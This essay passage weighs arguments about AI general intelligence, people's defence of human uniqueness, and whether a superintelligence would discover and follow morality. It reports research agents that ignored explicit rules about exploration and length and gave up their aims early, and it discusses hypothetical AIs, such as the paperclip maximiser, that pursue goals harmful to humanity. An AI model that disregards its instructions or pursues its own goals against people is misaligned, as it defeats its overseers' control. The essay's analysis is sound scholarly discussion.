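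Unlike a benchmark question, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, had no known answer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of the Millennium Prize problems, offering a million dollars for a solution to each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof.

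The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents deserve less credit for originality, but AI still did much of the mathematics. In November, he and Alpöge released a proof without the outside force. Terence Tao's post on it, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, describes the work as heavily AI-assisted.

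These results are strong evidence against the view that only humans can reason abstractly or do original mathematics, but weaker evidence that AI has a broad range of abilities. In his Persuasion essay, Jerry Kaplan complains that benchmarks reveal little about practical usefulness. He points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam may still be unfit to practise law. This objection applies less to the proof, because proving theorems is what mathematicians do.

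### Tasks without an answer key

The best current reason to doubt that machines have general intelligence is that the tasks they have mastered, such as puzzles, maths exams and computer-checked proofs, are verifiable. A task is verifiable if something can check the result, as a computer can check a proof or time a program. An agent can then try a thousand variations and keep the best. Researchers have no such check for deciding which question is worth asking, or when to abandon an idea after three months of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

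Their evidence comes largely from a study that all three of them helped to write. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The agent could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

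The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half the credit unspent. A repeat of one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

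Two papers are a small sample, as Kirgis and colleagues say, and graders who had spent months on a question and knew that an AI had written the answer might have favoured their own approach. The team has released the material from one project so others can judge it. The models were also older than the ones that did so well in the autumn. Very few people could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, and general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require it. But the agents seem to have worked less like competent adults, since a sensible graduate student who got the same bad review twenty times would change the plan or ask for help.

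Other tests of open-ended work have gone better. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored login details. Kirgis and colleagues also mention an AI-written paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. They give such successes little weight because developers can generate many papers cheaply and report only the accepted ones, and because human reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

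Kapoor and colleagues do not hold the human-uniqueness view. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and write that agents cannot "yet" do open-ended research. Their doubts are about timing, including how soon these abilities will change society. Cal Newport sounds more categorical in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". But his claim is about two companies and leaves open what other people or methods might achieve.

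Jerry Kaplan's doubt is more general. He thinks any process of self-improvement levels off. He imagines a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page, then one second, then a tenth of a second, but can never fetch the page before the user asks. He is right that there must be a limit, but the example gives no reason to think it is near human ability. It could be far above, as a car's top speed is far above any runner's.

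### Performing without understanding

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but a rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones people hand in. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside are asking questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following a program that shuffles symbols in this way doesn't understand either.

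Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He also held that brains are machines that think, and that anything with the same causal powers could think too.

The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do the work in his head and walk outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". David Cole's version of the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this reply. Suppose that people ask the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers will not reflect Searle's memories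 or opinions. If running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is somebody other than Searle, so his ignorance is no evidence against it. This shows that the thought experiment can't rule out such a mind, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

Searle wrote about programs that used hand-written rules to answer questions about restaurant stories. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models fatally undermine his argument. These models do work differently, since they turn words into long lists of numbers and learn from examples. But a person could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese, so the change of design alone doesn't answer Searle. Philosophers remain divided, and Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes people who agree that the models have passed Turing's test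 but disagree about whether the models think.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had already raised a form of this objection in 1949, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of its own feelings. Turing replied that the only way to be certain that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people politely assume that others do.

The disagreement matters a great deal for whether AI systems have minds and whether anyone can wrong them. It has almost no bearing on what they can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. A room that could handle every task a capable adult can handle would have general intelligence in the sense of ability. People can reserve the word "intelligence" for creatures that understand, but that wouldn't make the room any worse at those tasks.

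### Doubts about the concept

Jerry Kaplan says that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 that people have several intelligences, such as linguistic, spatial and musical. If Gardner is right, people and machines cannot be compared on a single scale. Kaplan concludes that talk of AI overtaking human intelligence makes little sense. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the field's name, which she says has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and now covers programs as different as those that predict protein shapes and those that play Go.

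This case has some merit. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites many scholars who dispute both "intelligence" and "generality". In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet. Anyone who claims that a machine is 20% more intelligent than a person should explain what the percentage measures.

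Intelligence can be compared without a single scale. Someone who could beat a swimmer in the pool, a weightlifter at the bar and a sprinter on the track would be more athletic than all three, even though nobody can say exactly how much more athletic the swimmer is than the weightlifter. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the word "intelligence" isn't arbitrary even for humans.

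A reader commenting on Kaplan's essay asked whether he denied that AI was getting better at programming, mathematics and many other tasks. Kaplan doesn't, and he writes that AI is revolutionising research across his university. Given that, the worry about powerful machines can be restated as a list of things they can do, without using the word "intelligence".

### Calling AI a tool

Suppose the Chinese room gets a new rule book, and the man inside produces letters that persuade pensioners to reveal their bank details. He has no idea that he is robbing anyone. The fraud works just as well as it would if he understood the letters, and perhaps better, since he might then stop. A machine's lack of understanding therefore doesn't protect the people it affects. If caring about people requires understanding, that lack also removes one reason to hope that the machine will hold back.

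People who expect AI to remain a tool usually also mean that it will have no aims of its own. Kaplan thinks that an AI's goals will always come from people, and he expects even a superintelligent one to sit and wait for input. He says that if a system did anything else, that would be a bug. This claim about goals doesn't follow from anything that Lucas, Searle or Dreyfus argued. A chess program has an aim without understanding anything, and a machine with great general ability might in principle have no aims at all.

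Kaplan defends the claim by saying that computers have always worked this way and that he sees no persuasive evidence of a change. But instructions now cover much more than they used to. People tell an agent to produce a research paper and leave it alone for six days. In that time it has to choose thousands of smaller aims for itself, and it can choose badly without any will to rebel. Calling the result a bug is fair, but doesn't make it less harmful. Kaplan agrees that AI can be dangerous and wants governments to regulate it.

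The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. They ignored each of these rules at some point, though nothing suggests they did so on purpose. The damage was two papers that no conference would have accepted. The same carelessness in an agent with access to a hospital's records or a company's bank account would matter much more, whether or not the agent had anything like human intelligence.

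## Why people hold on to human uniqueness

The arguments for human uniqueness don't establish a clear limit on what machines can do, yet many people find the view obvious. Part of the reason may be how people feel when a machine does something that used to be a human speciality. Psychologists have studied this in a series of experiments, but their findings can't show that the view is false, since a comforting belief may still be true.

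### The article about trees

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go, Stanford researchers Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro noticed that people seemed defensive about the news. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports Santoro's impression that conversations kept turning to what AI still failed at, as though people needed to hear that the world had not changed much.

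Santoro and Monin suspected that people were treating AI as a rival group. According to social identity theory, people get part of their identity from the groups they belong to, and they define those groups by contrast with others. A town whose football team always loses to the next town's may start to pride itself on its music festival instead. Santoro and Monin thought people might respond to AI in the same way, by changing their idea of what makes someone human.

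The 2023 paper *The AI Effect* describes five studies with 5,111 participants in all. In the first, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. The researchers expected people to see ten of these as shared with AI, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces, and the other ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, feeling love and being moral. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, even at doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

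In the second study, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article on the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than the others did. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared traits, such as logic, as less essential, but they didn't.

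The other three studies addressed possible objections. One tested whether the effect came simply from thinking of a non-human thing in human terms, in which case AI itself would hardly matter. Another tested for demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. This was a risk here because anyone who reads about AI and then gets a list of human traits can guess roughly what the experiment is about. The last study dropped the article and only mentioned that AI was advancing. The effect appeared again, and Monin told Simmons that it appeared every time they mentioned advances in AI.

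These checks do not show whether people felt threatened. Someone who has just looked at a blackbird and is then asked what defines a robin will mention its red breast, because that distinguishes the two birds. Reading about AI may likewise make people think of what separates humans from AI, even if they don't feel threatened, simply because AI is now the obvious comparison.

### Two meanings of "AI effect"

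Santoro and Monin's term "AI effect" already had another meaning. AI researchers have long used it for the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. Monin describes this habit too, saying that each advance brought the refrain that it was "not real intelligence" but only mimicry and pattern matching, although people also learn by imitation.

The older effect changes what people mean by intelligence, while the newer one changes what they think matters most about being human. Someone shows the older effect by saying that chess never really took intelligence, and the newer one by granting that the computer is clever but saying that love is what makes us human. The responses of Santoro and Monin's participants were closer to the newer effect.

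When people respond to impressive machines by emphasizing distinctively human traits, their response works against the shared-values view. Morality is one of those traits, so they put more emphasis on it as a human trait just when a believer in shared values would expect machines to be acquiring it. The response also makes human uniqueness much less reassuring. A person who now bases it on love and conscience no longer claims that AI will be too weak to do harm. She may end up imagining an AI that is very capable but not moral, much as the independence view allows, without having considered any argument about goals.

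The experiment doesn't show that people go this far. Participants rated how essential morality is to humans, and someone could give it the highest rating and still think a machine might learn it. Other evidence suggests that people credit AI with thought much more readily than with feeling. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and various other beings. They rated its thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. They rated its experience, meaning its capacity to feel, below that of every other being except robots. Polls that find low trust in AI's ethics fit the same pattern.

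Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, found a similar retreat in earlier experiments. A preliminary study showed that a Go champion's defeat by AI threatened people's idea of humans as rational and refined. Participants prompted to compare humans with machines then tended to rate emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as something humans do better.

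That position is hard to hold if machines seem to have emotions too. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people see a humanlike mind in assistants and robots with social and emotional skills. This led them to judge real people as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities no human has, because people then noticed how it differed from humans. Chatbots with such skills may therefore make people less sure that humans are special.

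### Since ChatGPT

Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened. Later studies have produced conflicting results.

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked 133 adults the same questions before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, according to a summary by the psychologist who blogs as pilyoung. Afterwards, participants rated their own ability to act and to feel more highly, but saw those abilities as less unique to humans. The sample was small, and answering the same questions twice can itself change people's answers. If the result holds up, though, exposure to a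 capable AI can weaken people's belief in human uniqueness without reducing their pride in their own minds.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports that people downgrade an ability once machines have acquired it, an effect Santoro and Monin had expected but didn't find. In the first of its three experiments, which had 920 Chinese participants in all, some people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the capacity to think and act. Others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third group read nothing. All then rated abilities like planning, communication and thought on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 after the text about ChatGPT, 5.20 after the one about the Roomba and 5.01 with no text.

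This result is hard to interpret because the scale has humans at one end and robots at the other. Someone who has just read that robots are excellent planners may move their answer towards "robots" because planning now seems important for robots, without thinking it any less important for people.

The second experiment gave more direct evidence of threat. Reading about capable robots made people feel that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling partly explained why they rated agency lower. Their ratings of feelings and desires didn't change. In the third experiment, half the participants read that robots' behaviour was enough to prove humanlike agency, and half read that it wasn't. The first group rated agency as less essential to humans, but which text participants read accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings.

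The paper suggests that Santoro and Monin got a different result because machines have long had some of the shared traits they tested, like computing and detecting sounds, so people had already mostly stopped seeing those traits as uniquely human. This is plausible for those traits, but less so for logic and language, which were on the same list.

Heavy users of AI may see less of a gap between humans and AI. For *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, the teenagers gave humans an average of 8.41 for planning and acting on purpose, and AI 4.63. For feeling, they gave humans 8.69 and AI 2.71. Those who used AI more reported smaller gaps, mostly because they rated AI higher. But teenagers who already think AI has a mind may be more inclined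 to use it. The measure of AI use also counted unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint, which seems unlikely to change how people compare humans with AI.

Some people may go further and start to see themselves as machines. *LLMorphism* (2026) defines its title as the mistaken belief that human thought works like a large language model, for example that people talk by predicting the next word. The paper is conceptual and suggests experiments for others to run. If this idea is spreading, it would weaken belief in human uniqueness even if people's opinion of machines stayed the same.

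### Kasparov and the pawn

In 1989 an interviewer reminded the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, that computers had already beaten two top grandmasters, and asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov replied. He said a machine would always be a tool to help players prepare, and no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether the interviewer could imagine a machine writing a novel or conducting their interview.

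*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts the first game of Kasparov's February 1996 chess match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about the dangers of superintelligence. Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily capture it. The sacrifice broke up his pawn structure and opened the board, but Deep Blue had no forced way to win the pawn back. Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", of a kind he had thought no computer would make. He lost the game.

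Kasparov had believed that computers couldn't grasp the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. In a sense he was right, because Deep Blue scored positions by a fairly simple method and had nothing like his feel for the game. But it searched through enormous numbers of future positions, where those effects showed up as better or worse results. That search led it to the move that a grandmaster would have found by intuition.

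Yudkowsky and Soares call Kasparov's mistake mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical simple machine. They guess that he expected a chess computer to play like a human with the inspired parts missing. On their account, this mirrors anthropomorphism, the assumption that a non-human mind works like a human one. Both mistakes treat the human way of thinking as the only one that works, so people who anthropomorphise conclude that a working mind must be humanlike, while people who mechanomorphise conclude that a mind unlike ours can't work.

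Mechanomorphism can also make people afraid of the wrong thing, such as the AI of a familiar story, which blindly carries on with its task until it destroys humanity, never realising that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be disastrous, but they think an AI capable of this would know what its makers had meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that mechanomorphism has an evolutionary origin. Our ancestors had to tell animals from everything else, and the brain still handles the two separately. Some people with brain damage can't recognise animals by sight but can recognise objects, and others have the opposite problem. So perhaps we sort the world into living minds and mere things, and put computers among the things. They acknowledge that this is speculation. The patients show that the brain recognises animals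 and objects in separate ways, but this does little to explain what a chess champion expects of a computer.

A simpler explanation, which Turing gave for such claims, is that people generalise from the machines they have seen. Kasparov knew chess computers as opponents he could beat. He also had more to lose than most people from being wrong, and the two defeats the interviewer mentioned didn't make him hesitate.

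Kasparov's picture of the machine was still good enough to win him the 1996 match. After the first game he avoided giving Deep Blue anything concrete to calculate towards, so it played aimlessly, and he won three games to its one. He concluded that it had a weird, inflexible kind of intelligence and that he had "a few years left" as champion, but Deep Blue beat him in the 1997 rematch. Yudkowsky and Soares credit him for noticing in 1996 that the pawn move didn't fit his theory, and for saying so instead of explaining it away.

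### Capable robots and AI-made art

Kasparov had both his livelihood and his pride at stake, and the two are hard to separate in other people too. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only obey. The first group disliked robots more, opposed robotics research more, and saw robots as a greater threat, both to human identity and to jobs, safety and resources. Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition to research, but the practical threats often explained more of it, so some people who insist that machines must remain tools may mostly be afraid of losing their jobs.

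Experiments on art come closer to isolating pride, because researchers can hold the work constant and change only its supposed maker. Hedrih's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) describes four such experiments by Kobe Millet and colleagues. Each participant compared two works, either both by AI or both by humans, after being told that one was by a human and the other by AI. Dutch students listening to music (206 people) and British adults looking at paintings (298 people) both felt less awe at the work they were told was by AI. In the last experiment, 800 people judging posters also rated the "AI" poster as less creative and said they were less likely to buy it.

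In the third experiment, with 404 people, the bias appeared only among those who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. In the fourth, it was strongest among people with that belief. Millet and colleagues' title, *Defending humankind*, suggests that these people were protecting a cherished belief, but they may just have been applying it consistently. Someone who sincerely thinks that machines can't create should rate a picture as less creative after hearing that a machine made it. The experiments can't distinguish this reasoning from being hurt by the idea that machines can create.

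People may also care about how something came to exist. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes how viewers read brushstrokes as evidence of an artist's effort and insight, and feel that some essence of the artist passes into the work by touch. A father can know his daughter's drawing isn't especially good and still keep it on the fridge because she made it. Identical work can also lose value in much less personal settings. For *When AI Does the Work* (2026), researchers showed the same public health slogans to 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, and attributed them at random to an AI or a human professional. People found evaluating the slogans less meaningful when they believed an AI had written them.

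The same thing happens with sympathy. The Independent (Uganda)'s *People prefer human over AI in emotional talk* reports on nine experiments with more than 6,200 people, who valued sympathetic replies written by AI more when they believed a human had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its finding in its title. These people recognise what AI can do and still want a human, so a preference for human work is poor evidence that someone believes in human uniqueness, at least as a claim about ability.

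### Telling caution from defence

People who say that a new system is only matching patterns may have good reasons. Companies that sell AI profit from inflated claims. Machines have also passed famous tests without showing the wider ability that people expected to go with them. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that beating the world chess champion would take general intelligence. Deep Blue did it and could do almost nothing else, so people were right to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence, even though this was an example of the older AI effect.

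One way to tell caution from defensiveness is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. Suppose a translator says that AI will have mastered her trade when it can translate a comic novel and make readers laugh in the right places. If it later does so and she replies that humour was never much of a test, she is probably defending her belief. But if she points out that the AI had seen a published translation, she has a real objection, and she can propose a novel that nobody has translated. Kasparov set a clearer test by publicly making a prediction that a single match could disprove.

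Cautious people should hold humans to the same standard they apply to AI. A critic who dismisses an AI's poem because it borrows from earlier poets would have to dismiss most human poets too. It is fair to object that the AI produced a thousand poems and somebody picked the best, but the same objection could be made about a human.

Researchers could separate the two motives by varying the quality of the evidence and the threat independently. Participants would read about either a well-designed test of AI or a sloppy one. In each group, the test would show AI matching humans either at something the participants were proud of or at something they hardly cared about. People who were being cautious would doubt the sloppy test, while people who were being defensive would doubt the result that threatened their pride. None of the experiments on human uniqueness described here used this design. Santoro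 and Monin, for example, varied whether people heard about AI's progress, but not how good the evidence was.

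## The case that a more intelligent AI would discover morality and follow it

Someone who gives up human uniqueness and accepts that machines may outthink people can still hope that the machines will be good. An old line of thought in philosophy supports that hope, and it assumes nothing about how engineers train the machine:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks. If torturing a man for fun is wrong, it is wrong even in a town where everybody enjoys watching.
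2. Greater intelligence finds more truths, including moral ones.
3. Recognising a moral truth moves whoever recognises it to act on it.
4. So a superintelligent AI would act morally.

The claim that there are moral truths is called moral realism. The claim about being moved is a version of motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right gives anyone at least some motive to do it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three are true, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

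Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A person can have a motive to do the right thing and a stronger motive to do something else. Most readers of Lutz's sewer story cared a little about the endangered bats and much more about the pipe. For the AI to act morally, moral truths would have to motivate it more strongly than anything else does.

### Socrates and Kant

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates discusses the common belief that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He thinks they have misjudged how much pleasure and pain their choice will bring. A pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, just as a nearby tree looks taller than a distant church tower. A man who drinks too much tonight has overrated this evening's fun and underrated tomorrow's headache, and he would have gone home if he had judged them correctly.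 Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, summarise Socrates' position as the claim that nobody does wrong knowingly. On that view, a mind that judged pleasures and pains perfectly would never do wrong.

Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses what is worse for them, but everyday experience suggests otherwise. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) observes that people think "I know I shouldn't, but" at every slice of cheesecake. Even if Socrates is right, this argument would show only that an AI that reasons perfectly never knowingly acts against its own interests. That protects people only if harming them is bad for the AI. Socrates argues in the *Gorgias* that injustice damages the soul of whoever commits it, but nobody has shown that it would damage a machine.

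Plato's *Republic* applies the same idea to politics. On J. L. Mackie's reading, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), people can trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because knowing the Good makes them pursue it, whatever else they may want. Trusting a superintelligence with the world because it would understand ethics relies on much the same assumption. The encyclopedia reports that contemporary philosophers reject the idea that a grasp of morality overrides every other motive.

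Immanuel Kant based morality on reason. Most advice, such as "save money if you want a house", depends on what a person wants. Kant thought moral commands apply whatever a person wants and bind any rational being, which would include a rational machine. He also held that an act has moral worth only if someone does it because it is right. By that standard, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of losing customers gets no moral credit, and Kant used a similar example himself.

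Kant's theory supports the claim that a rational AI ought to be moral, but gives little reason to predict that it will be. Kant didn't claim that rational beings always obey the moral law, and people often recognize it and break it. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* he even allowed that a supremely rational being might use its reason only to satisfy its inclinations, without ever suspecting that there was a moral law.

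### Whether there are moral truths to discover

Moral realism is a respectable view. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Leonard Dung, *Analysis*, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

Mackie, one of the best-known opponents of moral realism, thought that a real moral truth would have to determine what people ought to do and also make them want to do it. Since nothing else in the world has that power, he concluded that there are no such truths and that ordinary moral claims are false. Most realists reply that moral truths don't need this power. A woman who is exhausted or depressed may know that she ought to visit her sick uncle and still feel no desire to go. This is a reasonable defence of moral truths, but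 it weakens the moral-discovery argument because it means someone could recognise a moral truth without being moved by it.

People can reject moral realism and still care about right and wrong. Häggström is very sceptical of it and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. But if there are no moral truths, an AI can't discover them. It could still find out what people value, as an anthropologist might, without adopting those values.

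### Whether intelligence would find them

The standard example of an intelligent AI that does terrible things is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom made famous. Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that this AI shouldn't be called a superintelligence. A superintelligence is supposed to outdo people in practically every field, including ethics, so it would presumably notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

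The argument has some force. It would be odd if a mind mastered mathematics, medicine and history but not ethics. We can't observe moral truths under a microscope, but we can't observe mathematical truths that way either, and people still discover those by thinking. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that one is likely. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who denies evolution, but we don't expect to meet many. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, although the regime had given many of them personal reasons to oppose it.

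One reason for doubt is that we have no way to check answers to moral questions. AI's most impressive results have come on tasks where answers can be checked, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned good ideas because of poor evidence. Moral philosophers have less to go on than those agents did, and they still disagree after more than two thousand years. Careful reasoning can remove the contradictions from someone's moral beliefs, but two people might each end up with consistent beliefs and still disagree about everything important. Häggström also points out that intelligence helps a mind reject falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If no moral claims are true, a more intelligent AI should be less likely to believe any.

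Realists answer that reflection can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs more consistent. They can point to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. This seems plainly irrational, and a realist may conclude that a fully rational mind would drop such a preference. On this view, a mind far more intelligent than any human's would also see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing.

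But Parfit's man hasn't made any factual mistake for more intelligence to correct. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. If he is still irrational, then intelligence doesn't guarantee this kind of rationality, and an AI could be very intelligent but have little of it.

### Whether knowing is enough to move anyone

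David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He meant that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason doesn't create their desires. Suppose a woman at a station learns that the airport train is about to leave. She will run if she wants to catch a flight, but she will stay where she is if she came to the station to meet a friend.

Philosophers who agree with Hume often add that we change our beliefs to fit the world but try to change the world to fit our desires. A gardener who believes it is raining will change his mind when he sees sunshine, but if he wants rain, the sunshine doesn't show that he is wrong to want it. So learning facts, even moral ones, doesn't seem enough to produce a new desire. Häggström applies this to an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It might work out that its plan to kill all humans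 breaks the Ten Commandments, and carry on because it cares only about Go.

Dung's main reply to Müller and Cannon is that the independence view, as he reads it, allows a superintelligence to be the best moral reasoner in the world and write superb ethics papers. The view is only that such a mind might not care about morality. A superintelligence could also reconsider its final goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already has. Dung gives the example of a footballer whose goal is for his team to win. Changing that goal might lead him to join the other side, which would hurt his team, so the goal itself gives him a reason to keep it.

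Humans do seem to change their final goals, as when a banker becomes a monk. Dung suggests that the real final goals of humans may be basic drives for things like food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems too narrow, since people also love their children and their gods for their own sake. His other suggestion, that human minds and AI systems may work differently, is more plausible. Häggström also admits a circularity in his own version of the argument. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which someone who believes that moral truths move every intelligent mind would deny.

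In *Moral Motivation*, Michael Huemer answers Hume as a realist. He argues that Hume's theory looks right only because people test it on neutral beliefs, such as the belief about the train. He thinks the belief that going to the airport would be good is different because it is already about what to do. He also points out that people often refuse things they crave, such as chocolate cake, because they judge it unwise to eat them.

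Huemer is right that a belief about what is good points towards an action, but it can do so without causing anyone to act. The cake example doesn't settle whether a belief can motivate someone without a desire, because a person who refuses cake may want to be healthy. Every human who has acted on a moral belief also had human desires, so it is hard to know which caused the action. This matters more when predicting how an AI will behave than when predicting how people will, because an AI may not have those desires.

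If moral judgements always move people, as internalism says, and beliefs alone never do, as Hume held, then moral judgements can't be beliefs. They would be more like feelings, and there would be no moral truths for anyone to believe. A defender of the moral-discovery argument therefore has to reject Hume's view or find a way round it. Many realists avoid the problem by giving up internalism instead. In the survey that Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, which says that moral judgements move people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as the desire to be good. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% hold both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks that realists are especially likely to be externalists.

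The philosopher Michael Smith has a good argument for internalism. Suppose a woman who regularly protests outside an abortion clinic is persuaded that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks internalism best explains why motives follow judgements so reliably. Externalists answer that she is a good person who wants to do what is right, so when she changes her mind about what that is, her behaviour changes too. Both explanations fit her equally well, but they lead to different predictions about an AI that never wanted to do what is right.

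### People who know and do not care

In philosophy, an "amoralist" is someone who makes moral judgements but has no motivation to follow them. The skilled fraudster may be one, and so may psychopaths, though some psychopaths also have problems with reasoning. The philosopher Peter Railton cites such problems as evidence that learning about the world and learning to respond to its moral features depend on each other. If he is right, AI systems would tend to acquire moral abilities as they become highly intelligent. But this is a claim about what is likely, and Dung replies that having moral abilities does not by itself motivate a system to act on them.

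Patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, may be a clearer case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they perform normally on many tests of intelligence and reasoning, and the philosopher Adina Roskies says their moral judgements match those of other people. But they often fail to act on those judgements, and their skin doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged material. Roskies calls them a "walking counterexample" to internalism. Her critics say the patients may lack genuine moral concepts, or may have some motivation to act on their judgements.

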